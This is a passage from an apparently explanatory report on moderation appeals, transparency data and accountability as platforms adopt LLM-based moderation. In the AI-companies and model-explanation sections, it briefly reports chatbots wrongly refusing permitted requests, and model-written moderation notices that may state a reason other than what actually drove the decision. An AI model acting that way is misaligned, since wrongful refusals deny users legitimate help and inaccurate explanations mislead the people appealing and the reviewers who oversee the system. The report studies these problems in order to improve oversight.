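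Now suppose the model that removed the posts also decides the appeals. It has the same policy and the same post, so it mostly repeats its first decision and restores only 1,000 posts, 20% of those wrongly removed. The overturn rate falls to 4%. Managers could easily conclude that removals had become more accurate, although the model wrongly removed as many posts as before.

| Situation | Wrongful removals | Appeals | Posts restored | Overturn rate |
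|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide appeals | 100,000 | 23,000 | 4,000 | 17% |
| The same model decides appeals | 100,000 | 23,000 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Reviewers decide, and the model makes half as many mistakes | 50,000 | 21,500 | 2,000 | 9% |
| Reviewers decide, but a longer form puts off half of the people | 100,000 | 11,500 | 2,000 | 17% |

A lower overturn rate can mean better removals or worse appeals. The rate is more useful for noticing a sudden change, such as the 2020 jump in YouTube's reinstatements, when the same kinds of people appeal and the same kinds of reviewers decide.

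Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of removals. By rechecking 1,000 of them, experts could estimate the 10% rate to within about two percentage points, with far less work than deciding 23,000 appeals. They could test the appeal stage by rechecking a sample of rejected appeals. In this example, when reviewers decide the appeals, about 5% of those rejected concern posts that broke no rule, compared with 18% when the same model decides.

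According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings. It received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 pieces, equal to 35% of the number of complaints. The results varied greatly by rule.

| Rule | Removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Restorations per 100 complaints |
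|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 3 | 94 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 14 | 55 |
| Spam | 10.94 million | 4 | 27 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 23 | 17 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21 | 12 |

(Some complaints and restorations concern earlier removals, so the ratios are approximate.)

Only about one in 40 cybersecurity removals led to a complaint, presumably from the people with the best case, so we can't conclude that nearly all the removals were wrong. The low figure for hateful conduct is ambiguous too. Facebook may have removed these posts more accurately, or people may appeal the removal of insults whether or not they have a case. The second review may also have repeated the misunderstandings of the first, as happened with the Instagram post about Arabic slurs.

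Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Because the denominator is all automated actions, this rate corresponds to the 0.4% in the invented example, not the 17%. Meta calls it only an approximate indicator, since some restorations do not correct an error and some errors are never reversed. For Facebook posts, the rate was 23.1% in Italian and 5.9% in Slovenian. Facebook may moderate Italian less accurately, or Italian speakers may be more likely to appeal.

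Appeal outcomes are even harder to compare across companies. Large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed for the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Kieran Maynard's tally of the companies' own reports. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Such suspensions save reviewers' time, but a platform that wrongly rejects valid appeals may also count them as unfounded and penalize the people who filed them.

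### One wrong entry and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a figure on the ground with batons. Sixteen months later, Facebook's software removed it. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of material from criminal organizations, and the software removed posts that matched the bank. The post had three views and nobody had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

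The software also removed other people's copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers sided with them in 210 cases (98%). Yet Meta left the image in the bank, where it could trigger further removals. In the case that reached the Board, Meta first removed the cartoon under its rule on dangerous organizations, then rejected the user's appeal and upheld the removal under its rule on violence and incitement. It later conceded that neither rule applied.

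Each successful appeal reversed one removal but left in place the bank entry that had caused them all. Meta did have a system for noticing such patterns, and the appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team around the time of the removal. A month later the image was still in the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone who could remove it.

When the Board took the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and cancelled the related penalties, which also helped people who had never appealed. In the invented example, 95,000 people never appeal, so correcting the cause of a mistake can do far more good than deciding individual appeals well.

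Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". It stops enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if those appeals are a large enough share of the total, so that reviewers can look at the image again. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates would mislead because later steps correct some of the errors.

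A circuit breaker can work quickly. Suppose an image breaks the rules and reviewers mistakenly restore 10% of the copies that people appeal. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the first five appeals all succeed is 1 in 100,000. For the cartoon, with its 98% success rate, the chance was about 90%. Meta could have paused the removals after five appeals. Users couldn't trip the breaker just by filing many appeals, because only successful ones count.

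LLMs make this kind of correction harder because posts that a model misreads for the same reason may have no image or sentence in common, so there is no single entry to delete as there is in a bank. The platform would have to group successful appeals by rule, language and the words that the model relied on, then fix the prompt and run the new version over past removals. It would also need someone other than the model to decide the appeals. If the model decided them and restored only 20% of the posts it had wrongly removed, the chance of five successes in a row would be about 1 in 3,000, and the breaker would almost never trip.

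### What EU law requires

The European Union's 2022 *Digital Services Act* has three articles that deal with appeals. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account to give them a statement of reasons that includes the rule it applied, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision.

Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free internal complaint system, which must also be open to people whose reports the platform has rejected. If a complaint shows that a decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body outside the company.

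The phrase "not solely" is ambiguous. Many readers would assume that a person must review each complaint. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the words may instead allow staff to supervise the system at a higher level, and adds that the stricter reading could require an enormous amount of labour.

Facebook's figures allow a rough estimate of that cost. In the first half of 2025, it received about 6.1 million complaints in the EU over removed content and closed accounts. If each reviewer works 900 hours in half a year and spends two minutes on each complaint, Facebook would need about 225 reviewers. At ten minutes per complaint, it would need about 1,100. It would need more to handle complaints about advertisements and rejected reports, and to cover some two dozen languages. Still, Meta reports having about 40,000 people in its safety and security team, so human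 review of every such complaint looks expensive but feasible.

It is unclear how many complaints human reviewers were handling even then. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to resolve, while the median notice of illegal content on Facebook took 9.2 hours, and Meta says it reviews all such notices manually. The difference suggests that software decided many of the complaints, though shorter queues or easier cases could also explain it.

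If the looser reading is right, much depends on what supervision involves. Staff would catch many of the failures in the invented example if they rechecked a random sample of rejected complaints, could overrule the model, and had to act on what they found. If they only receive alerts, the platform may repeat the failure in the police cartoon case.

### What outside dispute bodies find

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that regulators had certified nine outside dispute bodies in eight EU countries by 2026. Eder, Russo and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for one of the bodies, User Rights, and for a company that sells moderation software. Most of the bodies are free for users, and the platforms cover the costs. The decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith.

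These bodies usually decide against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and some 88% favoured the user. But in 72% of all cases, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the Centre found for the user by default. When it could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). User Rights found against platforms in 84.4% of its proceedings in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance.

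Default decisions may also explain why other totals vary so much. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 52% for the first half of 2025, while Maynard calculates 85.5% for the second half from the platforms' own reports. The platforms' decisions are unlikely to have become that much worse in six months.

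Even the 59% is not an error rate, because the cases are far from a random sample. Maynard counts roughly one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, and people who go that far probably feel strongly that they are right. The bodies then reject cases outside their remit. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible.

Advocacy groups also choose many of the cases. Three groups that campaign against hate speech or for more accurate media coverage brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content. They looked for rule-breaking posts that platforms had left up, and they won 68% of the time. When people complained to Facebook that it had left up content they had reported, Facebook reversed its decision about 10% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with Facebook in 55% of the disputes of this kind that it reviewed.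 Facebook may be too slow to admit mistakes, but selection may also explain much of the gap, because Appeals Centre Europe saw a much more carefully chosen set of posts.

Platforms also affect the sample by deciding when to supply the content for review. If a company mostly supplies it when it expects to win, the overturn rate will be too low. Finally, a body that received only borderline cases might overturn half of them even if the platform decided every easy case correctly.

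The results still help identify weak spots. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, the vast majority of which involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had not assessed. This doesn't establish how much Slovak hate speech platforms miss, but it gives them a reason to review a random sample of Slovak posts.

Winning a dispute often changes nothing for the user. Complainants at User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's services. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of posts that platforms removed after its decisions for the three campaign groups. Even a successful dispute can take months. A Czech photographer who complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude got the picture back in March 2026.

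### When the whole account is gone

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post, and it can also leave people without a way to complain. In March 2026 Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, learned that Meta had flagged her accounts for fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review, as Constantin recounts from New York Times reporting. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

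In September 2026 Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. She told The Canadian Press that she could reach only AI chatbots, which did not resolve the problem (CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026)).

The Oversight Board heard many similar stories when it considered its first account ban. Many of the more than 750 public comments came from people who said Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. Some reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Others had opened new accounts just to pay for Meta's customer support, and some of them then lost those accounts too, for evading the ban. The Board agreed with Meta about the account in question, whose owner had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board warned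 that an appeal is not effective if the company runs it through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs".

Meta said in its March 2026 announcement that people would still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Hanson's rejection seems inconsistent with this, because Constantin describes it as automated and Meta told Hanson it was final. She may have received it before the announcement, or a person may have made the decision and software sent the message. Ault's description is consistent with Meta's statement if the chatbots only handled support and a person was deciding, or would have decided, a formal appeal. Users cannot tell whether a person decided their case. Meta could clear this up by stating in each rejection whether a person had looked at the case, and by publishing the share of account appeals that people decide.

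These stories can't show how often Meta wrongly bans people, since users without complaints have no reason to sign petitions. They are also weak evidence about LLMs, because Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, and some of the bans described to the Board happened before the wide rollout. The appeals are a separate matter, because a person can correct a mistake no matter which tool made it.

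In the first half of 2025, before the rollout, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically, according to Meta's figures. Most were presumably fake. Facebook received 3.8 million complaints and restored about 862,000 accounts, which left more than 2.9 million complaints unsuccessful or undecided. If only 1% of those came from people who had done nothing wrong, about 29,000 people remained locked out.

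Reviewers can't correct some wrongful bans by looking at the content again. After hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organization in New York, Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers had posted such material, a second look at the posts would only have confirmed the violation. To recognize the mistake, a reviewer would have needed login records or Rodney's explanation. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after a newspaper intervened.

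People in this position have few ways to appeal outside the platform. The Oversight Board can't take account cases directly from users. Appeals Centre Europe accepts account disputes, except those about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, two situations that recur in these complaints. Platforms have also sent it the relevant content too rarely for it to decide many cases. By March 2026, it had reviewed fewer than 150 account suspensions out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed.

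An LLM could improve account appeals if it brought in new information. It could read the user's explanation, check it against the login history and earlier posts, and give a reviewer a short file with the evidence on both sides. This would make the appeal a real second review and reduce the time human reviewers need for the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

Lesser penalties would also help. When an Instagram account breaks the rules, Meta only stops it from broadcasting live, which many users never do, and then closes it permanently, with no temporary suspension in between. A temporary ban on posting would reduce the harm of a wrongful decision while the appeal is pending.

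### Explanations written by a model

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting that platforms have begun to use LLMs to write the statements of reasons that the DSA requires. These could be considerably better than standard notices. A standard notice might tell the baker only that the photo broke the rule on restricted goods. A model could write, "We removed this because the plug emoji next to 'message me' can indicate an offer of drugs." The baker would then know what to answer, and could read the notice in any language.

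But as the audit of reclaimed slurs suggested, the stated reason may not be what caused the decision. Suppose the model removed the baker's photo mainly because of the account's earlier posts but mentioned only the emoji. The baker could explain the emoji convincingly and still lose the appeal, without ever learning that the earlier posts mattered.

Older systems could also give users the wrong reason, as the police cartoon shows. A platform using an LLM can test a stated reason by removing the detail it cites, such as an emoji, and running the post again. If the model still flags the post, that detail was not necessary for the decision. The test takes one more run, so a platform could do it before sending each notice.

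An explanation of a decision can be useful even if it doesn't describe what caused the decision. A judge's written reasons may not describe everything that went on in the judge's mind, but the parties can argue with them and a higher court can reject them. A platform could treat its notices the same way. If a user showed that the stated reason was wrong, the platform would restore the post unless a human reviewer found another violation and gave the user a new chance to respond. Under this rule, Meta could not have merely replaced one mistaken reason with another in the cartoon case.

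Fluent explanations can also mislead the people who are supposed to check the model. In a related experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, 450 people had to find illegal posts in a simulated feed, choose the German law each one broke and explain their choice. An AI assistant gave one group a single suggestion with a short rationale, and gave another group arguments for and against several laws. A third group had no help. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than people who saw one suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve people's explanations and sometimes made them worse.

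The participants were reporting posts, not deciding appeals, and professional reviewers might be harder to mislead. But a reviewer who starts an appeal by reading the model's confident explanation of why the post broke the rules is in a similar position. Platforms could have reviewers decide before they see the model's reason, at least in a sample of cases, and measure how often seeing it changes their minds. If reviewers nearly always agree with the model when they see its reason but much less often when they don't, they are providing little real supervision.

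### Appeals at AI companies

Users of AI products have fewer formal rights and often less information. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the moderation policies of 14 web-based generative AI tools. The policies covered moderation practices broadly but usually lacked detail on how companies carried them out, and they were not specific about how to appeal. OpenAI's statement that it "may" reassess a decision fits this pattern.

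Gao and colleagues also studied Reddit discussions of such tools. They found that the tools' moderation systems blocked malicious requests across a wide range of products, but that users were often frustrated by the systems' mistakes and by the support they received afterwards. People who post about moderation on Reddit are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so the study can't show how common the mistakes are. It does suggest that AI companies, like the platforms before them, are neglecting what happens after a moderation decision.

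The DSA may only partly help these users. Its complaint system applies to online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, so it is more likely to cover a chatbot shared in a public store than a private conversation.

Most moderation in a chatbot takes the form of refusals, which few people would think to appeal. When a model wrongly refuses a request, the user can reword it or try a different product, which takes less effort than writing to the support desk. The user loses little, but the company doesn't get the information an appeal would have given it. It could recover some of this information by looking for requests that users reworded after a refusal, and by having people check a random sample of refusals, including those after which the user left.

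## Transparency reports and accountability

A user who appeals learns, at best, about one decision. To judge the whole system, outsiders depend on figures that platforms publish about themselves, and any of the usual figures can look better while enforcement gets worse. These are the number of removals, the share of removed content that the platform found before anyone reported it, prevalence, precision and the results of appeals.

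### What the published figures measure

In 2018, as EFF recounts, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% "before any human sees it". Like Meta's later detection rates, the figure is only a share of what the company removed, but a senator could easily have understood it to mean that Facebook caught 99% of all terrorist content.

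Suppose people post 1,100 violations and a platform removes 100 of them. Its software found 95 of these, and users reported the other five. The platform can truthfully announce that it found 95% of the violations it removed before anyone reported them, though 1,000 violations are still up and its recall is only 9%.

The share can also move in the wrong direction. If the platform hides its report button, so that only one report leads to a removal, the share rises to 99% (95 of 96). If it instead hires people to read reports properly and removes 205 reported posts, it catches three times as many violations as before, but the share falls to 32%. Meta agreed to introduce two-click reporting in the EU, which could lower its share in the same way by helping it catch more violations.

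The other figures have similar weaknesses.

| Figure | What it is useful for | How it can look better while enforcement gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | Seeing how much the platform does under each rule | The model wrongly removes more posts |
| Share found before a report | Seeing how much the platform relies on its users | Users give up reporting |
| Prevalence | Estimating how often users see violations | Whoever labels the sample misses more of them |
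| Precision | Estimating how often a removal is correct | The platform removes only the most blatant violations |
| Overturn rate on appeal | Noticing sudden changes | The model that removed the posts also decides the appeals |

Reading the figures together helps because a model that wrongly removes more posts will raise the number of removals but should also lower precision. The drop in precision will show up only if whoever labels the samples can recognize the model's mistakes. Even then, the five figures don't include recall.

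### The EU's two sets of records

The DSA requires platforms to publish regular reports with moderation totals. They must also send the statement of reasons for each restriction, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. Since July 2025 the Commission has prescribed common templates for the reports, so outsiders can compare them with the database by computer.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for eight large platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The platforms had sent the database 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. The table compares the number of actions that six of them took on their own initiative under their own rules. The two columns should be nearly the same.

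| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Someone who used only the database would think that YouTube hardly moderated its users' videos and comments. Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries and one of the highest for its transparency report. They suspect that some companies have separate teams or procedures for the database and the reports.

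The labels for automation are just as unreliable. Meta reported that software made 81% of Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, including 94% of those for nudity but only 11% of those for violence and incitement. This breakdown is useful because it shows which rules the software enforced largely by itself. But in the second half of the year, Facebook and Instagram marked no database entries as fully automated, although their reports for the same months again described extensive automation.

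X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had usually acted on the day the content appeared. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) reports that other researchers had noticed a similar contradiction at X in 2023, so the problem has lasted for years. Taken literally, the labels would mean that TikTok had fully automated 91% of its decisions and Facebook none.

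Some of the confusion may be unintentional, because companies interpret "fully" and "partially" automated differently. LLMs will make these labels even less informative, because a word list, a classifier and an LLM can all make fully automated decisions but fail in very different ways.

The new reports also include accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is nearly useless here. If 0.1% of posts are violations, software that removes nothing is right 99.9% of the time. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but 52% recall, which is the share of violations the software caught.

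Facebook's reported recall of 52% is new information, since Meta's global reports emphasize precision. It would mean that Facebook's automated systems missed almost half of all violations. However, the platforms are very unlikely to have measured recall in the same way. X reported 98.65%, while YouTube reported 99.96% for ads and 0.15% for user content. The last figure would mean that YouTube's software caught about one in 670 violations by users. A platform would get a much higher recall if it counted only the violations somebody eventually found than if it also estimated how many it had missed by searching a random sample of everything it had left up.

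The DSA also requires these figures for each official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave none, and three platforms gave figures by country. Country figures are a poor substitute, since a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Even full compliance would not cover Arabic or Burmese, the languages of two of Meta's best-documented failures.

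The data can also arrive late. The median entry from X reached the database 31 days after the decision, and TikTok sent nothing on 36 days of the half-year. Journalists investigating removals during an election campaign might have to wait until after the vote for the data.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of automation and automatic checks before publication. Such checks would catch a missing language code but not a false statement. In *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Brandes, an independent researcher, tested a standard format check on made-up decision records. It rejected every record that lacked a required field, but it accepted one in which the rule, the scope and the way to challenge the decision were all blank.

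Brandes also lists ten questions that a record of a contested decision should answer. The DSA database's format covers four fully and two partly. It has no place for why the case was unclear, what the decision depends on, whether somebody else could reproduce it, or how to challenge it. The notice sent to the user should contain more than the public entry, including how to appeal. Brandes also examined 25 real entries, one from each of 25 platforms, and in 18 of them the free text did not explain why the content fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the results. Still, other researchers have found similar gaps. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that platforms rarely fill in the field for a link to the rule.

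The DSA has made these contradictions visible. Before it, nobody outside Meta could have compared two official accounts of the same removals. The comparison shows that at least one account is wrong, but not which. Finding out requires access to the decisions themselves, and the database contains neither the posts nor enough information to locate them.

### Who answers for a decision

Accountability requires more than disclosure. Brandes quotes the scholar Mark Bovens, who defines it as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question and judge it, and that person may face consequences. For an enforcement system, this means identifying who chose the rule, who approved the system that applies it, who can stop that system, and who answers to the person harmed.

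If a platform writes its own rules and employs its own reviewers, one company has all four answers. They may still be hard to find, as they were when Meta's engineers received an alert about the Colombian police cartoon but the image stayed in the bank.

Outsourcing split accountability for moderation between two companies. The platform wrote the rules, while the contractor hired, trained and supervised the people who applied them. If a reviewer made a mistake, the platform could blame the contractor's training and the contractor could blame the guidelines. Responsibility for working conditions was also unclear. Meta set the work, but Sama, its long-time partner in Kenya, employed the moderators. Harrison Dupré recounts that Sama was called a "sweatshop" because of how they were treated.

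When a platform uses a supplier's LLM to moderate content, another company becomes involved in moderation. Dominant AI companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta still seem to develop most LLM-based moderation systems, according to ECNL, so a smaller platform is likely to depend on one of them.

| Question | With a contractor | With an LLM supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the rule? | The platform, though the contractor's trainers interpret it | The platform writes the prompt, but the supplier's training fills the gaps |
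| Who approved the system? | The platform hires the contractor, which chooses the reviewers | The platform tests one version, and the supplier may later change it |
| Who can stop it? | Either company can take a reviewer off the work | The platform can switch the model off, but often only the supplier can repair it |
| Who answers to the person harmed? | The platform, if anyone | The platform, which may not know why the model failed |

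A platform that contracts out human review can ask a supervisor what the reviewers have misunderstood and have them retrained. If it rents a model instead, it can rewrite the prompt but can't inspect the model's training, and the supplier may never see the posts that the model got wrong.

The platform should still answer to the user, because it chose the supplier and decided what the model could do without a person involved. To answer honestly, it needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of model changes and help investigate errors. It also needs one named employee who approves each version and another who can suspend it. Meta runs its own model, so it doesn't depend on an outside supplier, but it needs people in these roles too.

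### "The outcome of enforcement, and not the method"

In October 2020, during a women's health campaign in Brazil called Pink October, an Instagram user posted a pink image with eight photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer, five of them with visible nipples. Facebook's rules explicitly allowed such pictures when they were meant to raise awareness of the disease. But a nudity classifier removed the post because it failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image.

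The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board. Once the Board had selected the case, Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. It also argued that it didn't matter whether software or a person had decided to remove the post, and wanted the Board to focus on "the outcome of enforcement, and not the method", according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

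The Board refused. The post had already been missing for the rest of the campaign month, so restoring it in December did not undo the harm. The outcome alone would also have revealed little, because one restored post could mean that a reviewer made a mistake or that a classifier was removing posts about breast cancer all over Brazil. People need to know how the post was removed to judge which is more likely and what Facebook has to fix.

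In January 2021 the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook tell users when software had made a decision and let them appeal to a person. It also asked Facebook to continuously check a representative sample of automated removals, and to publish the number of these removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed. An outside auditor of LLM enforcement would ask for much the same today.

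According to Meta, Facebook committed to act on three of the recommendations and was still assessing three others a month later. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes how the company addressed the immediate fault by improving its software for analyzing images, collecting more training examples and using manual review when the software's confidence was lower. Visible changes related to the wider recommendations took longer, and some came from other sources. For example, Facebook now publishes the number of automated removals under each rule for the EU in its DSA reports.

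### What the Oversight Board can do about LLMs

By 2026 the Board was studying the method with Meta's help. In March its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta's plan for LLMs could bring significant benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals, if the company met its goals. The Board also called for independent oversight during the transition and for the data needed to assess performance accurately.

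On October 1 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use LLMs for moderation. The Board says it can draw on "early, confidential access" to the deployment of Meta's system. It asked the public how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how well the models handle less-resourced languages, images and video, and how outsiders should test them. It also named sarcasm, coded language and crises as areas of risk. The guidance is for the whole industry and is part of what Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

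Less than three weeks later, on October 20, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. According to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression. The dispute shows why the method matters, because a glitch and a deliberate decision can have exactly the same outcome. To tell them apart, somebody outside Meta would have to see which system acted, under which instructions, and who knew about it.

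The best argument for the Board is that it can sometimes get this information. Without its investigations, the public would probably not know about the faulty image bank in Colombia or the cropped carousel in Argentina. The Board also publishes its reasons, and its rulings on individual posts are binding.

The Board also has serious limits. It can decide only a small number of cases, Meta can decline its recommendations, and it can't fine the company. Confidential access may improve its advice, but the public will have to trust its account of what it saw. Meta also funds the Board, committing $130 million in 2019, $150 million in 2022, and at least $35 million a year through 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by InnovationAus. Despite this funding, the Board regularly overturns Meta's decisions. But the latest commitment ends in about a year, just as the Board is assessing the biggest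 change in Meta's enforcement since the Board's creation.

### Staff who can notice an error

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were running moderation. The two available summaries differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or even half of their former staff, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. In both accounts, some teams lost about half of their people. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

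The employees' account fits with Meta's announcement. In May 2026 the company said it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in platform integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

Some employees also suggested that opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the group can record only the cases it hears about, so part of the rise could come from the group becoming better known.

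Meta called claims of political enforcement "baseless". It said that the same rules apply to everyone, that users can appeal, and that its newer systems make fewer mistakes on average than people do. This doesn't answer the employees' complaint about staffing, because even if the systems are better on average, a company needs people who can notice where they do worse.

Suppose Meta checks a random sample of 10,000 removals, of which about ten (0.1%) are in Amharic. If precision in Amharic falls from 90% to 50%, overall precision drops by only 0.04 percentage points, which is far too little to notice. An employee who reads Amharic would find the problem in an afternoon by reviewing 50 Amharic removals.

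Such employees also notice mistakes that the tests don't cover, because they know that an election is coming or that a word has changed its meaning. But noticing a mistake achieves very little if the company has disbanded the team that could change the prompt or stop the model.

The number of staff is an imperfect guide to how well a company notices faults. Thousands of contractors who must follow a checklist may notice fewer faults than 50 specialists who have good tools and can question the rules. Meta's plan to rely on fewer, more expert people could therefore work. To judge whether it has, outsiders would need to know how many specialists cover each language and how long the company takes to fix reported faults.

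### Where EFF and the platforms disagree

EFF published eight recommendations on automated moderation in July 2026. It says companies should use automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and disclose when they use it. They should also audit their systems for bias, publish assessments of their effect on human rights, and check that outside vendors follow the same principles. EFF wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly and users to be able to supply context. In the last two recommendations, it asks governments not to mandate automated moderation or dictate technical choices to favour particular speech.

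Platforms would presumably welcome the advice to governments, and Meta already discloses some of its automation. The main dispute is over replacing people with software. Meta wants people to focus on the hardest and most consequential decisions, whereas EFF wants software to flag posts and people to interpret the context.

EFF's proposal mostly concerns posts that software has already flagged, so it wouldn't require people to look at every post, which no company could manage. In the first half of 2025, software made about 8.5 million removals on Facebook in the EU, not counting spam, ads and Marketplace listings. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 310 full-time reviewers, which Meta could afford. The stronger objections are that waiting for a person would leave serious violations up for longer, and that reviewers would have to look at millions of additional disturbing images.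 A platform could address both objections by removing severe violations at once and having people check only less certain or less urgent cases.

EFF and Meta also have different tests for when a model is good enough. EFF supports the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards under which a company should use automation only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. Meta says it deploys an LLM once the model consistently beats current methods. In a language with poor moderation, a model could pass Meta's test even if a third of its removals were mistakes. But if the company rejected the model on EFF's standard and kept its even less accurate system, users would be worse off. It would be better to use the new model with lighter penalties and publish its error rate so that people could press for improvement.

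### What an outside auditor would need

The DSA already requires independent audits, but they may not suit LLM moderation. Solarova et al. (2026) studied how auditors had assessed recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors on several large platforms. The auditors' methods came from financial reporting and IT controls, which deal with fairly static systems, and these methods work poorly on modern AI. LLM moderation poses the same difficulty, since a model that passed an audit in March may behave differently in June.

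An auditor of an LLM enforcement system would need at least four things:

- **A random sample of decisions**, including decisions to leave posts up, with the posts and whatever context the model had.
- **The policy prompt**, including examples and any hidden instructions. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether the model misapplied the policy or correctly applied a bad one.
- **The version history** of the policy, prompt, model and thresholds, with the name of whoever approved each change, so that the auditor can see who was responsible for a sudden rise in removals.
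- **Error rates by language and type of harm**, for both wrongful removals and missed violations, along with the labelled cases behind them, so that the auditor can check the company's figures.

The auditor should keep users' posts and the full prompt confidential, but the error rates can be public.

Such an audit would be affordable. If about 10% of removals are wrong, a sample of 400 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. Sampling 400 removals for each of ten rules in each of the EU's 24 official languages would require 96,000 removals. At two minutes each, one person could check them all in 3,200 hours. Having three people label every post would take 9,600 hours, or about 11 people working for half a year. Recruiting people who know both the rules and the less common languages would probably be harder than funding the work.

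Missed violations are harder to audit. If 0.1% of the posts left up are violations, a random sample of 96,000 would contain about 96 of them, too few to compare results across rules and languages. The auditor could add posts that users reported or a different model flagged, and correct for the extra sampling as Pinterest does.

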